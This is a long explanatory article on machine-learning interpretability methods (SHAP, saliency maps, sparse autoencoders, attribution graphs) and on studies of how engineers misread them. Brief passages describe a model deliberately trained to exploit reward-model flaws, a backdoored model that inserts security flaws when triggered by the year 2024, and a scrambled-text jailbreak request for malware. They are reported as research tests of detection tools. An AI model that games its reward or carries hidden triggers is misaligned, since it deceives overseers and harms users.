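Suppose a lender approves a loan only if the applicant earns at least $30,000 a year and has missed no payments. Approval is an output of 1 and refusal is 0. If an applicant meets both conditions, removing either one changes the output from 1 to 0. Ablation would therefore credit each condition with 1, and the credits would add up to 2.

The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, avoids this double counting. The calculation starts with neither condition met, adds the conditions one at a time, and records how much each changes the output. It then averages each condition's changes over both possible orders.

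| Order | Income adds | Payment record adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0 | 1 |
| Payment record first | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For any number of input features, the rule is

share of feature i = average over all orders of [v(S and i) − v(S)]

where S is the set of features that come before i in the order, and v is the model's output when only the listed features are present. The shares always add up to the difference between the output with every feature and the output with none.

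They do not show what would happen if one feature changed. Suppose a second lender approves anyone who meets at least one of the two conditions. Whichever condition comes first now adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each again gets one half. But if the applicant misses a payment, the first lender will refuse her and the second will still approve her.

Most models also need a value for every input, so the software has to substitute something for an "absent" one. SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, usually substitutes values from the training data, which serve as its baseline. Changing the baseline can reverse an explanation even if the model and the person's inputs stay the same. In the earlier formula, score = 2 × income − 3 × missed payments, an applicant who earns $40,000 gets a share of 2 × (4 − 5) = −2 for income if the average person in the data earns $50,000. If the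 average is $30,000, her share is 2 × (4 − 3) = +2.

### Two inputs that carry the same information

Correlated inputs cause a different problem. Suppose input b always equals input a, as when a database stores the same floor area twice. The models y = a and y = (a + b)/2 then make identical predictions for every flat. For a flat where both inputs are 4, with a baseline of 0, ordinary SHAP assigns all 4 points to a in the first model, but 2 points each to a and b in the second. Data in which a and b are always equal can't show which model is better, so chance in training may decide how the points are divided.

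A variant called conditional SHAP fills in an absent input with values that fit the known inputs. If b is 4, it fills in 4 for a. It then gives each input 2 points in both models. The explanations now match, but b gets half the credit in y = a, which doesn't use b.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated input features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. This is because, when two features are interchangeable in the data, any model in which one ranks higher has an equally accurate counterpart in which the other does. In the paper's experiments, the ranking of two features with equal effects flipped close to half the time, however strong the correlation. Changing SHAP's settings did not help, although the setting tested only approximates conditional SHAP. Rankings become stable when one feature's effect is sufficiently larger than the other's.

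Giving credit to groups of features avoids some of this. In the example, a and b together contribute 4 points in both models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that credit for single features fails even on some very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that credit for groups can succeed. But a group may be less useful to a loan applicant if she can change only one of its features.

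### Saliency maps and random weights

An image has far too many pixels for anyone to try them in every order. A saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most affected the output, usually relies on gradients instead. In the basic version, a single backward pass through the network calculates how fast the score for a label such as "bird" would change if each pixel changed slightly. The software then colours each pixel by the size of that rate. For the lender's linear formula, the same calculation returns the weights, 2 and −3.

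Gradients can miss inputs that matter. In the earlier network y = min(1, h1 + h2), both gradients were zero although the output was 1. A method called integrated gradients averages each input's gradient along a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the input's total change. As both units move from 0 to 1, each gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the rest, so each unit gets 0.5, the same as its Shapley value.

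In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting with the top layer and working down through the rest. After each step, they compared the new saliency map with the original. A map that explains the network's decision should change a great deal as the network loses what it has learned.

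| Method | How it works | What happened as the weights became random |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | One backward pass to the pixels | The map changed |
| GradCAM | Gradients at a late layer, which mark coarse regions | The map changed |
| Guided backpropagation | Like the gradient, but discards negative values on the way back | The map hardly changed |
| Guided GradCAM | Combines the two methods above | The map hardly changed |
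| Integrated gradients | Average gradient along a path, times the change in input | The map looked similar, but its positive and negative values no longer matched |

With integrated gradients, a viewer could still make out the bird after random values had replaced the trained weights in many layers. The method multiplies gradients by the input, so the shapes in the picture remain visible in the map regardless of the gradients. Adebayo and colleagues also found that some saliency maps looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without a trained model.

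In a second test, they trained new networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the false labels but could only guess on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of each image, such as most of a handwritten digit. An engineer looking for faults could have taken this highlighting as a sign that the network was working properly.

A later paper, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), showed that the results of these tests depend on the task. In a picture with one main object, a good explanation can look the same as an outline of the object. The paper therefore used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and produced clearly different maps for a random network, so it passed the modified test, as did the plain gradient. The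 original failures are good reason not to trust a map just because it looks right, but they don't prove that guided backpropagation always ignores the weights. A map that passes can still mislead people about the decision, even though it depends on the weights.

### Why correct credit can give the wrong advice

Suppose that two lenders score applicants on income alone:

| Income | Lender A's score | Lender B's score |
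|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 0 |
| $30,000 | 3.75 | 6 |
| $40,000 | 5 | 5 |
| $50,000 | 6.25 | 4 |

With a baseline of $0, both SHAP and integrated gradients assign a credit of 5 to an income of $40,000 for either lender. An applicant can't tell from this number whether earning more would help, because it would help with lender A and hurt with lender B.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that the same thing can happen with any input to a moderately flexible model. Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if the credits add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's credit depends only on its own function.

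The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The input feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about.
- The model could take many different shapes outside that range, as neural networks of reasonable size can.

The proof relies on the fact that, however the model behaves near the applicant, its behaviour further away can be adjusted to give the credit any chosen value. The credit alone therefore can't show whether a model's score rises or falls with income.

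Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as error rates. Suppose a rule based on the credits has at least an 80% chance of flagging any model in which extra income lowers the score. Its guaranteed chance of clearing a model in which extra income raises the score is then at most 20%, which is no better than flagging 80% of all models at random.

The theorem does not cover every case. If the model is linear, the credits identify its behaviour correctly. If the user asks only about a very small change, the gradient gives a reliable answer. For larger changes, the user can run the model many times with different inputs, as an auditor does by changing only an applicant's postcode, but this can be slow. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a model that reads X-rays, in which a watermark might appear in ten pixels, and assume its output cannot change faster than a known limit. About 20,000 runs would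 detect more than 90% of cases in which changing those pixels by 5% shifts the output by more than 1%, without any false alarms.

The theorem covers the worst case, and networks trained on real data may behave better. To check, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested how well each method could predict whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input, sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The image tests covered single pixels, so they provide less evidence about maps that people use to pick out whole regions.

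People do use credits to answer such questions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that interpreted Shapley values close to zero as showing that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. But an input with zero credit can still affect the output. If lender B's score fell back to 0 at some higher income, income would get no credit there, although changing it would still change the score.

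### How a sparse autoencoder finds internal features

Correctly crediting an output to its inputs still doesn't show what happens in between. To describe that, researchers need to find the model's internal features, which superposition can hide. In the earlier example, three features, A, B and C, shared two units. Someone who records those units' activations gets pairs of numbers such as (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87), but can't tell from the numbers alone that the second pair means A and B are both active.

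A sparse autoencoder is a small, separate network that tries to recover the internal features from such records. Researchers build one as follows:

1. They run the model on a large body of text and record the activations at one place inside it.
2. An encoder converts each set of activations into a much longer list of numbers, one for each candidate internal feature, and replaces negative numbers with zero.
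3. A decoder multiplies each number by its feature's arrow, meaning a fixed pattern of activations, and adds up the results to rebuild the original activations.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the rebuilding error plus a penalty for using many features.

In the standard version, if h is the original set of activations, ĥ is the rebuilt set and z is the list of feature values, training minimises the average of

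|h − ĥ|² + λ × (sum of the values in z)

where the researchers choose λ, the strength of the penalty. The penalty is what makes the autoencoder sparse, with only a few features active at a time. For (0.5, 0.87), it can set A and B to 1 and everything else to 0, because (1, 0) + (−0.5, 0.87) = (0.5, 0.87). People then label each internal feature by reading the passages that activate it most.

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place but not the calculation that produced them. A transcoder describes a block's calculation, because it learns to predict the block's output from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, an internal feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones.

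### From Dallas to Austin

Anthropic's researchers used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million internal features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model released in 2024. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how they draw an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps behind one output:

1. They replace the blocks that process each piece of text separately with the transcoder, and keep the attention mechanism.
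2. For the chosen prompt, they add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, so that every activation matches the original. The graph shows these corrections as error nodes, which nobody can interpret.
3. They hold the attention pattern fixed. Each internal feature then receives a plain sum of contributions from earlier ones, up to the threshold at which it becomes active.
4. They draw an arrow for each contribution and remove the least influential parts. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.

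An earlier feature's contribution to a later one is its activation times the virtual weight that connects them. In an invented example, a "Texas" feature with an activation of 2 and a virtual weight of 1.5 adds 3 to a "say Austin" feature, just as an income of 4 adds 8 to the lender's score. This split into contributions is exact for this prompt because the researchers have fixed or replaced every part that would make it inexact.

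Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". They grouped related internal features by hand and found two routes in the graph, one consistent with working out the state first and one with a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. In the first, "Dallas" activates "Texas", which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". In the second, "Dallas" directly makes "Austin" more likely.

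The graph describes the substitute model, so after settling the groups and labels, the researchers tested it on the original model. When they strongly suppressed the "Dallas" group, the "Texas" group also became less active, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the group for saying a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They then suppressed "Texas" and activated the "California" features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

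This is good evidence that the original model represents the state as a separate step, because changing that step alone produced the right capital for a different state. It doesn't show how much of the usual answer comes from that step and how much from the direct route.

### What the graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these cover only a small fraction of what the model does.

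Some of the gaps come from the transcoder, which had a reconstruction error of 21.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a smaller, 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues let the best transcoder run without corrections, and its top prediction matched the model's for 50% of prompts. They had left out prompts that the model got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence, so this was a harder test than ordinary text. When they used a scrambled mixture of capitals and misspellings to ask Claude for malicious software, it refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show how the model had recognised the request.

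Fixing the attention pattern leaves another gap. When the model was asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, it answered "B". The graph traced this answer to the letter B in the question but left out how the model picked 1945, because that happened in the attention mechanism. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* lists a later method, from July 2025, that explains attention patterns through interactions between internal features and adds them to the graphs.

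### Where these methods have worked

Researchers have had their clearest successes on large models in explaining particular behaviours and checking those explanations by intervening in the model. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to continue a rhyme that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before the model wrote the next line, its internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They found this kind of planning in about half the poems they examined.

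They also studied a model that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the system that scores a model's answers during training. One flaw was a preference for chocolate in recipes, and the model recommended adding chocolate to soup. Internal features for these flaws were active in every conversation, including those on unrelated subjects. Suppressing these features changed the answer from chocolate to vegetables. The researchers knew about the flaws in advance, so this was a test of the method rather than the discovery of an unknown fault.

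Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have rebuilt attribution graphs for open models, including Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. But Barez and colleagues list only a few applications of cross-layer transcoders, including a study of how a model compares numbers and another of how models represent different languages. They say there are few because transcoders are hard to train and use. Training a set for Gemma-2-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, takes an estimated 3,844 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip, and the computation required grows roughly with the square of the number of layers.

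Barez and colleagues say that probes and other methods trained on labelled examples may be more reliable than sparse autoencoders and transcoders when engineers already know what they are looking for. They describe a model trained to write secure code if the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws if it was 2024. A simple probe could detect when the trigger was active, ranking a triggered case above an untriggered one more than 99% of the time. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are more useful when nobody knows which concepts to look for.

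### Features that split or change between runs

A feature labeled "say 'during'" may cover only some of the contexts in which a model predicts that word. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active for all of them. Larger transcoders produced even narrower features. Researchers call this feature splitting. It can be helpful, as when a feature for "bank" splits into one for investment banks and one for river banks, but people then have to group related features by hand.

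A related problem is that a general feature can miss some of the cases it seems to cover. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S, which fails to respond to "short" because a more specific feature for "short" responds instead. An engineer who used the general feature to detect words starting with S would miss some of them.

The penalty can encourage this. In the example with three arrows, rebuilding (0.5, 0.87) from A and B requires two values of 1, totaling 2. If the autoencoder has room for a fourth arrow that points at (0.5, 0.87), it needs only one value of 1, which gives the same accuracy with half the penalty. If A and B often occur together, training may create a feature for the combination, and the feature for A will then be inactive in many texts where A is present.

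The features also depend on the random numbers that training starts with. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same text and the same part of Llama 3 8B, a Meta language model. Only 30% of the features were shared across runs. Features varied between runs in all three language models they tested, though the amount depended on the type of autoencoder. They conclude that researchers should treat the features as one useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

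In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the variation matters less than one might expect from the 30% figure. The features that recur between runs carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict text. Most of the others respond to rare surface details, such as particular spellings, and have little effect individually. Although these features differ from run to run, groups of them cover much the same range of activations each time. An engineer can therefore trust a feature more if it appears in several runs, but checking this requires doing those runs.

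### A simpler route than the model's own

A transcoder can reproduce a model's outputs using a different calculation from the one the model uses. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model whose workings the researchers knew. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step connections, and the usual penalties for active features could favour this replacement. The paper also gives preliminary evidence from language models, where cross-layer transcoders and transcoders trained separately on each layer sometimes imply very different explanations of the same behaviour.

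Ameisen and colleagues had seen a possible case with a prompt about Zagreb, Croatia and Copenhagen. Separate transcoders produced a seven-step chain through "Copenhagen" features, while the cross-layer transcoder put all of those features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it hides a loop in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features strengthen each other. If the original model has such a loop, the shorter graph misrepresents how the model works.

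In the Dallas example, a transcoder biased toward short routes would be more likely to omit the "Texas" step than to add it falsely. The direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin" is more doubtful, because the same bias could have created or exaggerated it.

Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in both the original and the substitute model and compared the effects. These were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew over further layers. Lindsey and colleagues therefore warn against relying on the method for safety audits. It may catch a problem, but there is a significant chance it will miss one, so finding nothing is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

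An attribution graph doesn't lead back to the weights either. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that transcoders use different functions from the network they imitate, which makes it hard to match their features to the network's weights and nonlinear steps. An engineer who knows that "Texas" leads to "Austin" can suppress the "Texas" features while the model runs, but still doesn't know which weights to change.

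## Do engineers read interpretability tools correctly?

Anthropic's researchers built their own method for tracing "Austin" and checked their interpretation by changing the model. Most engineers instead use ready-made tools, such as software that calculates and plots SHAP values, and often draw the wrong conclusions. The tool's output may misrepresent the model, or the engineer may misread accurate output. Even engineers who understand the output sometimes can't explain it in the terms a user needs.

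### Planted faults in census data

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six participants had a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve for each input feature, so its plots show the actual calculation. The other five had SHAP plots of a more complex model. Everyone received a tutorial.

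The researchers planted four faults in the data and asked about two other problems. They asked directly about each affected feature and counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing the fault.

| Problem | What the researchers did | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Set the age of 10% of high earners to the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Included education twice in different forms | 3 of 11 |
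| Arbitrary categories | Grouped weekly working hours into four broad bands | 3 of 11 |
| Duplicate labels | Gave federal employees three different job labels | 1 of 11 |
| Outdated data | Asked whether the model would work on current data | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples | Asked for improvements based on 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |

Participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average, mostly the two that involved no altered data. Together, they noticed the four planted faults 11 times out of a possible 44. They still rated their confidence in their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

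The false ages made the model predict high incomes at age 38, and the plots showed a spike there. One participant said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and decided that the spike made sense. This participant had the clear model, so the plot described the model exactly, but they mistook a fact about the model for a fact about people's incomes.

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data, models and tools. For each type of plot, no more than 5.6% could accurately describe what the scores on its axis meant, and about half did not understand them at all. Many mistook the scores for the model's predictions. With the lender's model, that would be like mistaking a credit of −2 for income for the applicant's total score.

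The researchers showed about half of the participants incorrect plots, with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it no less ready for use. Across the whole survey, only 18.3% gave the model a low readiness rating.

People read the additive model's plots more accurately than the SHAP plots. People with more machine-learning experience read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

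### When explanation methods disagree

An engineer who doubts one explanation can try another method, but its explanation may conflict with the first. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all said the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. Instead, they compared the top features, their order, and whether each feature raised or lowered the prediction.

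Suppose two methods give these explanations for a loan applicant's score:

| Rank | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missed payments (lower the score) | Missed payments (lower the score) |
| 2 | Income (raises it) | Income (lowers it) |
| 3 | Debt (lowers it) | Age (raises it) |
| 4 | Age (raises it) | Postcode (lowers it) |

Krishna and colleagues would measure their agreement in several ways:

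- Feature agreement is 3/4, because three features are on both lists.
- Rank agreement is 2/4, because missed payments and income have the same position on both.
- Sign agreement is 2/4, because missed payments and age are on both lists with the same direction.
- Signed rank agreement is 1/4, because only missed payments match in both position and direction.

Two further measures compare how the methods order a set of features that the engineer chooses.

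The researchers compared six methods on tables, text and images. One test used a neural network trained on the records of 4,937 defendants to predict whether COMPAS, a commercial tool, had rated them likely to reoffend. For 14 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two feature rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants. On news text, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely about which large patches mattered (a rank correlation of 0.90). But integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, had a correlation of 0.001 when they ranked single pixels.

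Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. On the tables, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradients multiplied by the input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed. The lender's formula shows how this can happen. For the applicant who earns $40,000 and has missed one payment, the gradients are 2 for income and −3 for missed payments, so missed payments rank first. Multiplying by the inputs gives 8 and −3, so income ranks first. Both rankings are correct, but they measure different things, and an engineer who thinks they conflict is misreading them.

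Krishna and colleagues showed 25 data scientists and researchers pairs of explanations, selected because they disagreed strongly, to find out how people choose between them. Participants chose SHAP in 66.7% of the comparisons that included it, and chose gradients multiplied by the input in 7.0% of the comparisons that included that method. Their most common reasons were that a method was newer or had better theory behind it (33%), that its explanation matched their intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%).

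None of these reasons involves testing the explanation against the model. Intuition is an especially poor guide when the model has a fault, because a correct explanation of a faulty model may look wrong. One participant raised this possibility, saying that an explanation based only on age and race could be a sign of biased data. Of the 14 participants who had encountered such disagreements at work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to resolve them, and two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation was to the model.

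*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This would make choosing a method easier, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

### Wrong answers and hidden shortcuts

Krishna and colleagues did not know the correct explanations, so they couldn't show which methods were wrong. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by training image models to rely on known shortcuts. In one case, they trained a model to estimate age from hand X-rays after adding a hospital tag to those of children who had not reached puberty. They counted a model as faulty if adding the shortcut to other images made it choose the associated category more than 85% of the time. For comparison, they used normal models in which this happened less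 than 10% of the time.

Attribution methods could reveal a visible tag when applied to an image that contained it, but they were less effective at revealing a blurred background. They could also wrongly suggest that a normal model relied on a shortcut. That error is in the tool's output, so an engineer can't correct it by reading the saliency map more carefully.

An engineer who does not suspect the tag might look only at X-rays without one, and for these the methods could not conclusively distinguish faulty models from normal ones. The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to judge whether a model that identified dog breeds was ready for use. None of the three kinds of explanation helped people find a shortcut they had not been warned about. Only one kind helped people who had been warned, and only when the shortcut was visible. This kind measures how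 much a prediction depends on a concept the user names.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different measure and concludes that some methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts.

### Do experts avoid these mistakes?

*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) compared practitioners who had interpretability tools with others who had none. In a preregistered experiment, 119 people answered questions about Titanic passenger data and a model that predicted who survived. Those with static plots spent a fifth as much time as those without tools and were 17% less accurate. Interactive tools did not solve the problem, and people found them harder to use.

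The researchers think that people settled for answers that seemed good enough. Suppose the model predicts that a 37-year-old first-class passenger will survive, and an engineer wants to know what would reverse the prediction. The engineer might choose raising the passenger's age to 70, because older passengers were generally less likely to survive. Because this passenger is in first class, that change would not reverse the prediction, but cutting the fare from $52.55 to $10 would.

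Unlike the 2020 survey, this experiment found no sign that experienced people made fewer such mistakes. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) looked at expertise more closely by watching 12 experts and 11 novices explore the Titanic data with SHAP plots. The researchers classified the participants using an AI literacy test and an interview. All were between 21 and 30, so even the experts were fairly early in their careers.

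Novices averaged 80.9% and experts 74.2% on ten questions about the data and the model. This difference could easily be due to chance, because its standard error, calculated from the reported spread of scores, is about 7 percentage points.

Experts started with the data, formed hypotheses, and used SHAP mainly as a check. They skimmed plots that looked familiar and sometimes wrote their own code instead. Novices moved quickly to the plots, studied each one closely, and often returned to them before answering. They also tended to accept what they thought the plots showed. One novice recalled a plot as showing that men were more likely to survive, although women were far more likely to.

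Experts asked more about how SHAP worked than novices did. One asked whether a value of −0.86 was a slope, when it was the credit assigned to a feature. But several experts wrongly blamed SHAP for problems in the data or the model, and only two recognised that the plots could help expose these problems. Novices could therefore misread a correct plot by trusting it too much, and experts by dismissing it.

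### Explaining a model to its users

Engineers may also have to explain a model to people with no technical training, as the EU's highest court requires of credit-scoring companies. *Beyond Accuracy, SHAP, and Anchors* (Abba Omar, Nahar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether written policies help engineers do this. The 124 participants were taking a graduate course in software engineering and machine learning, and most had some work experience.

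Participants designed explanations for an imagined phone app that checks pictures of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, and rates its severity from 0 to 4. Nurses or volunteers would use the app in mobile clinics and patients' homes. The explanations had to cover both how the system worked in general and how it reached particular diagnoses.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of six policies. Three were a single sentence asking for plain-language documentation and clear, accessible explanations. The other three added a detailed list of requirements, including that documents for untrained users be written at an eighth-grade reading level (about age 13). In each set of three, one policy's stated purpose was to preserve people's dignity, another's was to help people and AI work together, and the third had no stated purpose.

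The researchers scored each design against nine requirements, including these four:

| Requirement | Designs that met it |
|---|---|
| Gives evidence of the model's accuracy | 82% |
| Explains individual results in a way experts can follow | 68% |
| Describes the system and the model's role | 61% |
| Is clear and accessible to end users | 2% |

The longer policies led more people to describe the system's limitations, ways to reduce them, and how to report harm, but most designs still left these out. The longer policies made no difference to clarity (p = 0.97). The stated purpose affected only how often people mentioned limitations.

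Nearly every design (98%) highlighted parts of the eye image, but many did not explain how to interpret the highlighting. Most also reported Cohen's kappa, a statistical measure of agreement. The researchers had expected a good explanation to say in plain language what the rating meant, that it could be wrong, and how to decide what to do next.

The researchers think the policies had little effect because participants relied on techniques they already knew and wrote for people like themselves. An engineer can use a list to remember to mention limitations, but not to learn what a nurse already knows. Participants also judged their own writing poorly. Of the 31 who claimed to have evidence that their explanations were clear, the researchers agreed with only two. Some participants considered plain writing outside an engineer's job.

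A few engineers had misunderstood the tools, including one who printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers. But experts could follow most explanations of individual results, so the engineers' main failure was not putting them in the terms users needed.

The researchers judged clarity themselves and did not test the designs on nurses or patients. The course may also have influenced the results. It had just taught these techniques, and 63% of participants used Anchors, the one they had practised in a lab session. They were graded on discussing whether they had followed the policy, not on following it. Professionals who regularly meet their users might do better.

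### When the tools helped

Some engineers do use these tools to find faults. In Kaur, Nori and colleagues' survey, a participant with only two months of machine-learning experience worried about the spike in predicted income at ages 35 to 39, suspecting that it reflected one particular group of people, who would grow older while the model stayed the same. The false ages caused the spike, but the suspicion was a good reason to check the data. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues cite a 2016 demonstration in which LIME revealed that a model identified wolves by the snow behind them.

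*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that assesses knee arthritis from X-rays using medical concepts chosen by experts. Its performance improved significantly after experts edited its predictions. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) applies a similar idea to finding shortcuts by having computer science graduate students mark the concepts a model should not use.

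In each successful case, the tool presented the model's behaviour in familiar terms, such as age, snow or signs of disease, and someone knew enough about the subject to see what was wrong. For the knee model, experts had to supply the concepts in advance, and such concepts often do not apply to other tasks or even other datasets.

Engineers can avoid some wrong explanations by using a clear model. *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, reports that 18 of 43 researchers and practitioners surveyed used such models, and nine of them used no other kind of explanation. People can still misread a clear model's plots, as they did with the spike at 38.

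Many practitioners start with a failure instead of a plot. *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (2025) describes interviews with engineers who look for faults with print statements, logs and small tests. One used scripts to record the details of every failure in a table, and looked for patterns. Working this way gives an engineer a specific suspicion to test, which people looking for an unknown shortcut in Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues' study lacked.

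## Does progress on face recognition carry over to other models?

Interpretability tools helped engineers most when the output came in familiar terms. Everyone can tell an eye from a nose, and this has helped researchers learn a good deal about networks that process faces. Other engineers could borrow some of their procedures, but have little reason to expect the same findings in other models.

### From a photograph to a match

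A face-recognition system first finds the face in a photograph, then shifts, rotates and scales the picture so that the eyes, nose and mouth are in roughly standard places. A neural network converts the aligned picture into a list of numbers called a template. The system computes a similarity score between this template and one it stored earlier, and reports a match if the score is above a threshold.

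Real templates have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough for an example. Suppose the threshold is 0.7.

| Photograph | Template | Similarity to the stored photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Stored photograph | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | – |
| New photograph A | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.96 |
| New photograph B | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.48 |

The system multiplies the numbers in corresponding positions and adds the results. This gives 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96 for A, which is a match, and 0 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.48 for B, which is not.

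This last step is a sum, like the lender's formula, so anyone can divide the 0.96 exactly among the three positions. However, no position has a fixed meaning, because turning all the templates by the same angle would change their numbers but not their similarities, as with the arrows that stood for A, B and C.

Kim, Jain and Liu (2025), in *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition*, report that leading systems miss the right person in only 0.13% of searches through a gallery of 12.4 million, in tests by the US standards agency NIST. They also describe the templates as opaque, because each one blends scars, expression, age and everything else visible in the face. Jain, Deb and Engelsma (2021), in *Biometrics*, had listed this as an open problem, along with the effects of ageing. Even the best systems start to do worse when the two photographs are more than 10 to 12 years apart, and an opaque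 template makes it hard to tell which change in the face was responsible.

### Which parts of the face matter

*Canonical Saliency Maps* (John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar, 2021) argues that saliency methods designed for recognising objects reveal little about faces. Most mark a large patch in the middle of the picture, where the face always is, but a user needs to know which areas of the face are important.

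Their method covers one small square of a photograph at a time and records how far the network's confidence in the right answer drops. The software fits a three-dimensional model of a face to the photograph, finds the matching point on a standard frontal face, and plots the drop there. This produces a map for each photograph, and the researchers can average the maps because they all use the same standard face. The average barely changed after the first 1,000 photographs.

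They took a face-recognition network and adapted it to four other tasks. The important areas differed from task to task.

| Task | Area that mattered most |
|---|---|
| Recognising a person | Eyes and nose |
| Judging gender | Corners of the eyes |
| Estimating age | Many parts of the face |
| Finding the direction of the head | Nose |
| Recognising an expression | Between the eyebrows |

The researchers had expected the gender model to rely on the mouth, jaw and cheeks. They suspected that it had learned to use eye make-up as a cue, because its training photographs showed celebrities. They tested this on a few pictures of people with and without make-up. The model's confidence that a man was male dropped whenever he wore make-up, and sometimes it classified him as female. So few pictures can't show how often this happens, but the researchers had a specific suspicion to test because of the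 map.

The researchers also compared their maps with three methods designed for objects. They darkened the areas that each method marked, by the same total amount, and their own maps caused the largest fall in the model's confidence on all five tasks. This test somewhat favours their maps, which they make by covering areas and measuring the fall in confidence. In a separate survey of about 150 people, participants misjudged gender or expression more often when the areas marked by the new maps were hidden. These areas therefore matter to people as well, but the survey did not test whether seeing a map helps anyone use the model.

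### Training units to match parts of a face

A saliency map describes a network that has already been trained. In *Towards Interpretable Face Recognition*, Yin, Tran and colleagues (2018) instead changed the training so that each number in the template would depend on one part of the face. Each number came from a filter, a small set of weights that the network applies at every position in the image.

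They added two penalties. The first discouraged different filters from responding in the same places. The second used pairs of pictures, an original and a copy with a patch covered, and penalized changes to most of the template between them. Covering the nose should then alter only the few numbers that depend on the nose.

To see whether this worked, the researchers averaged the position of each filter's strongest response over 1,000 photographs. In an ordinary network, these average positions clustered near the middle of the face, at a mean distance of 6.9 pixels from their common centre in an image 96 pixels wide. The first penalty raised this distance to 17.1 pixels, and both penalties together raised it to 18.7.

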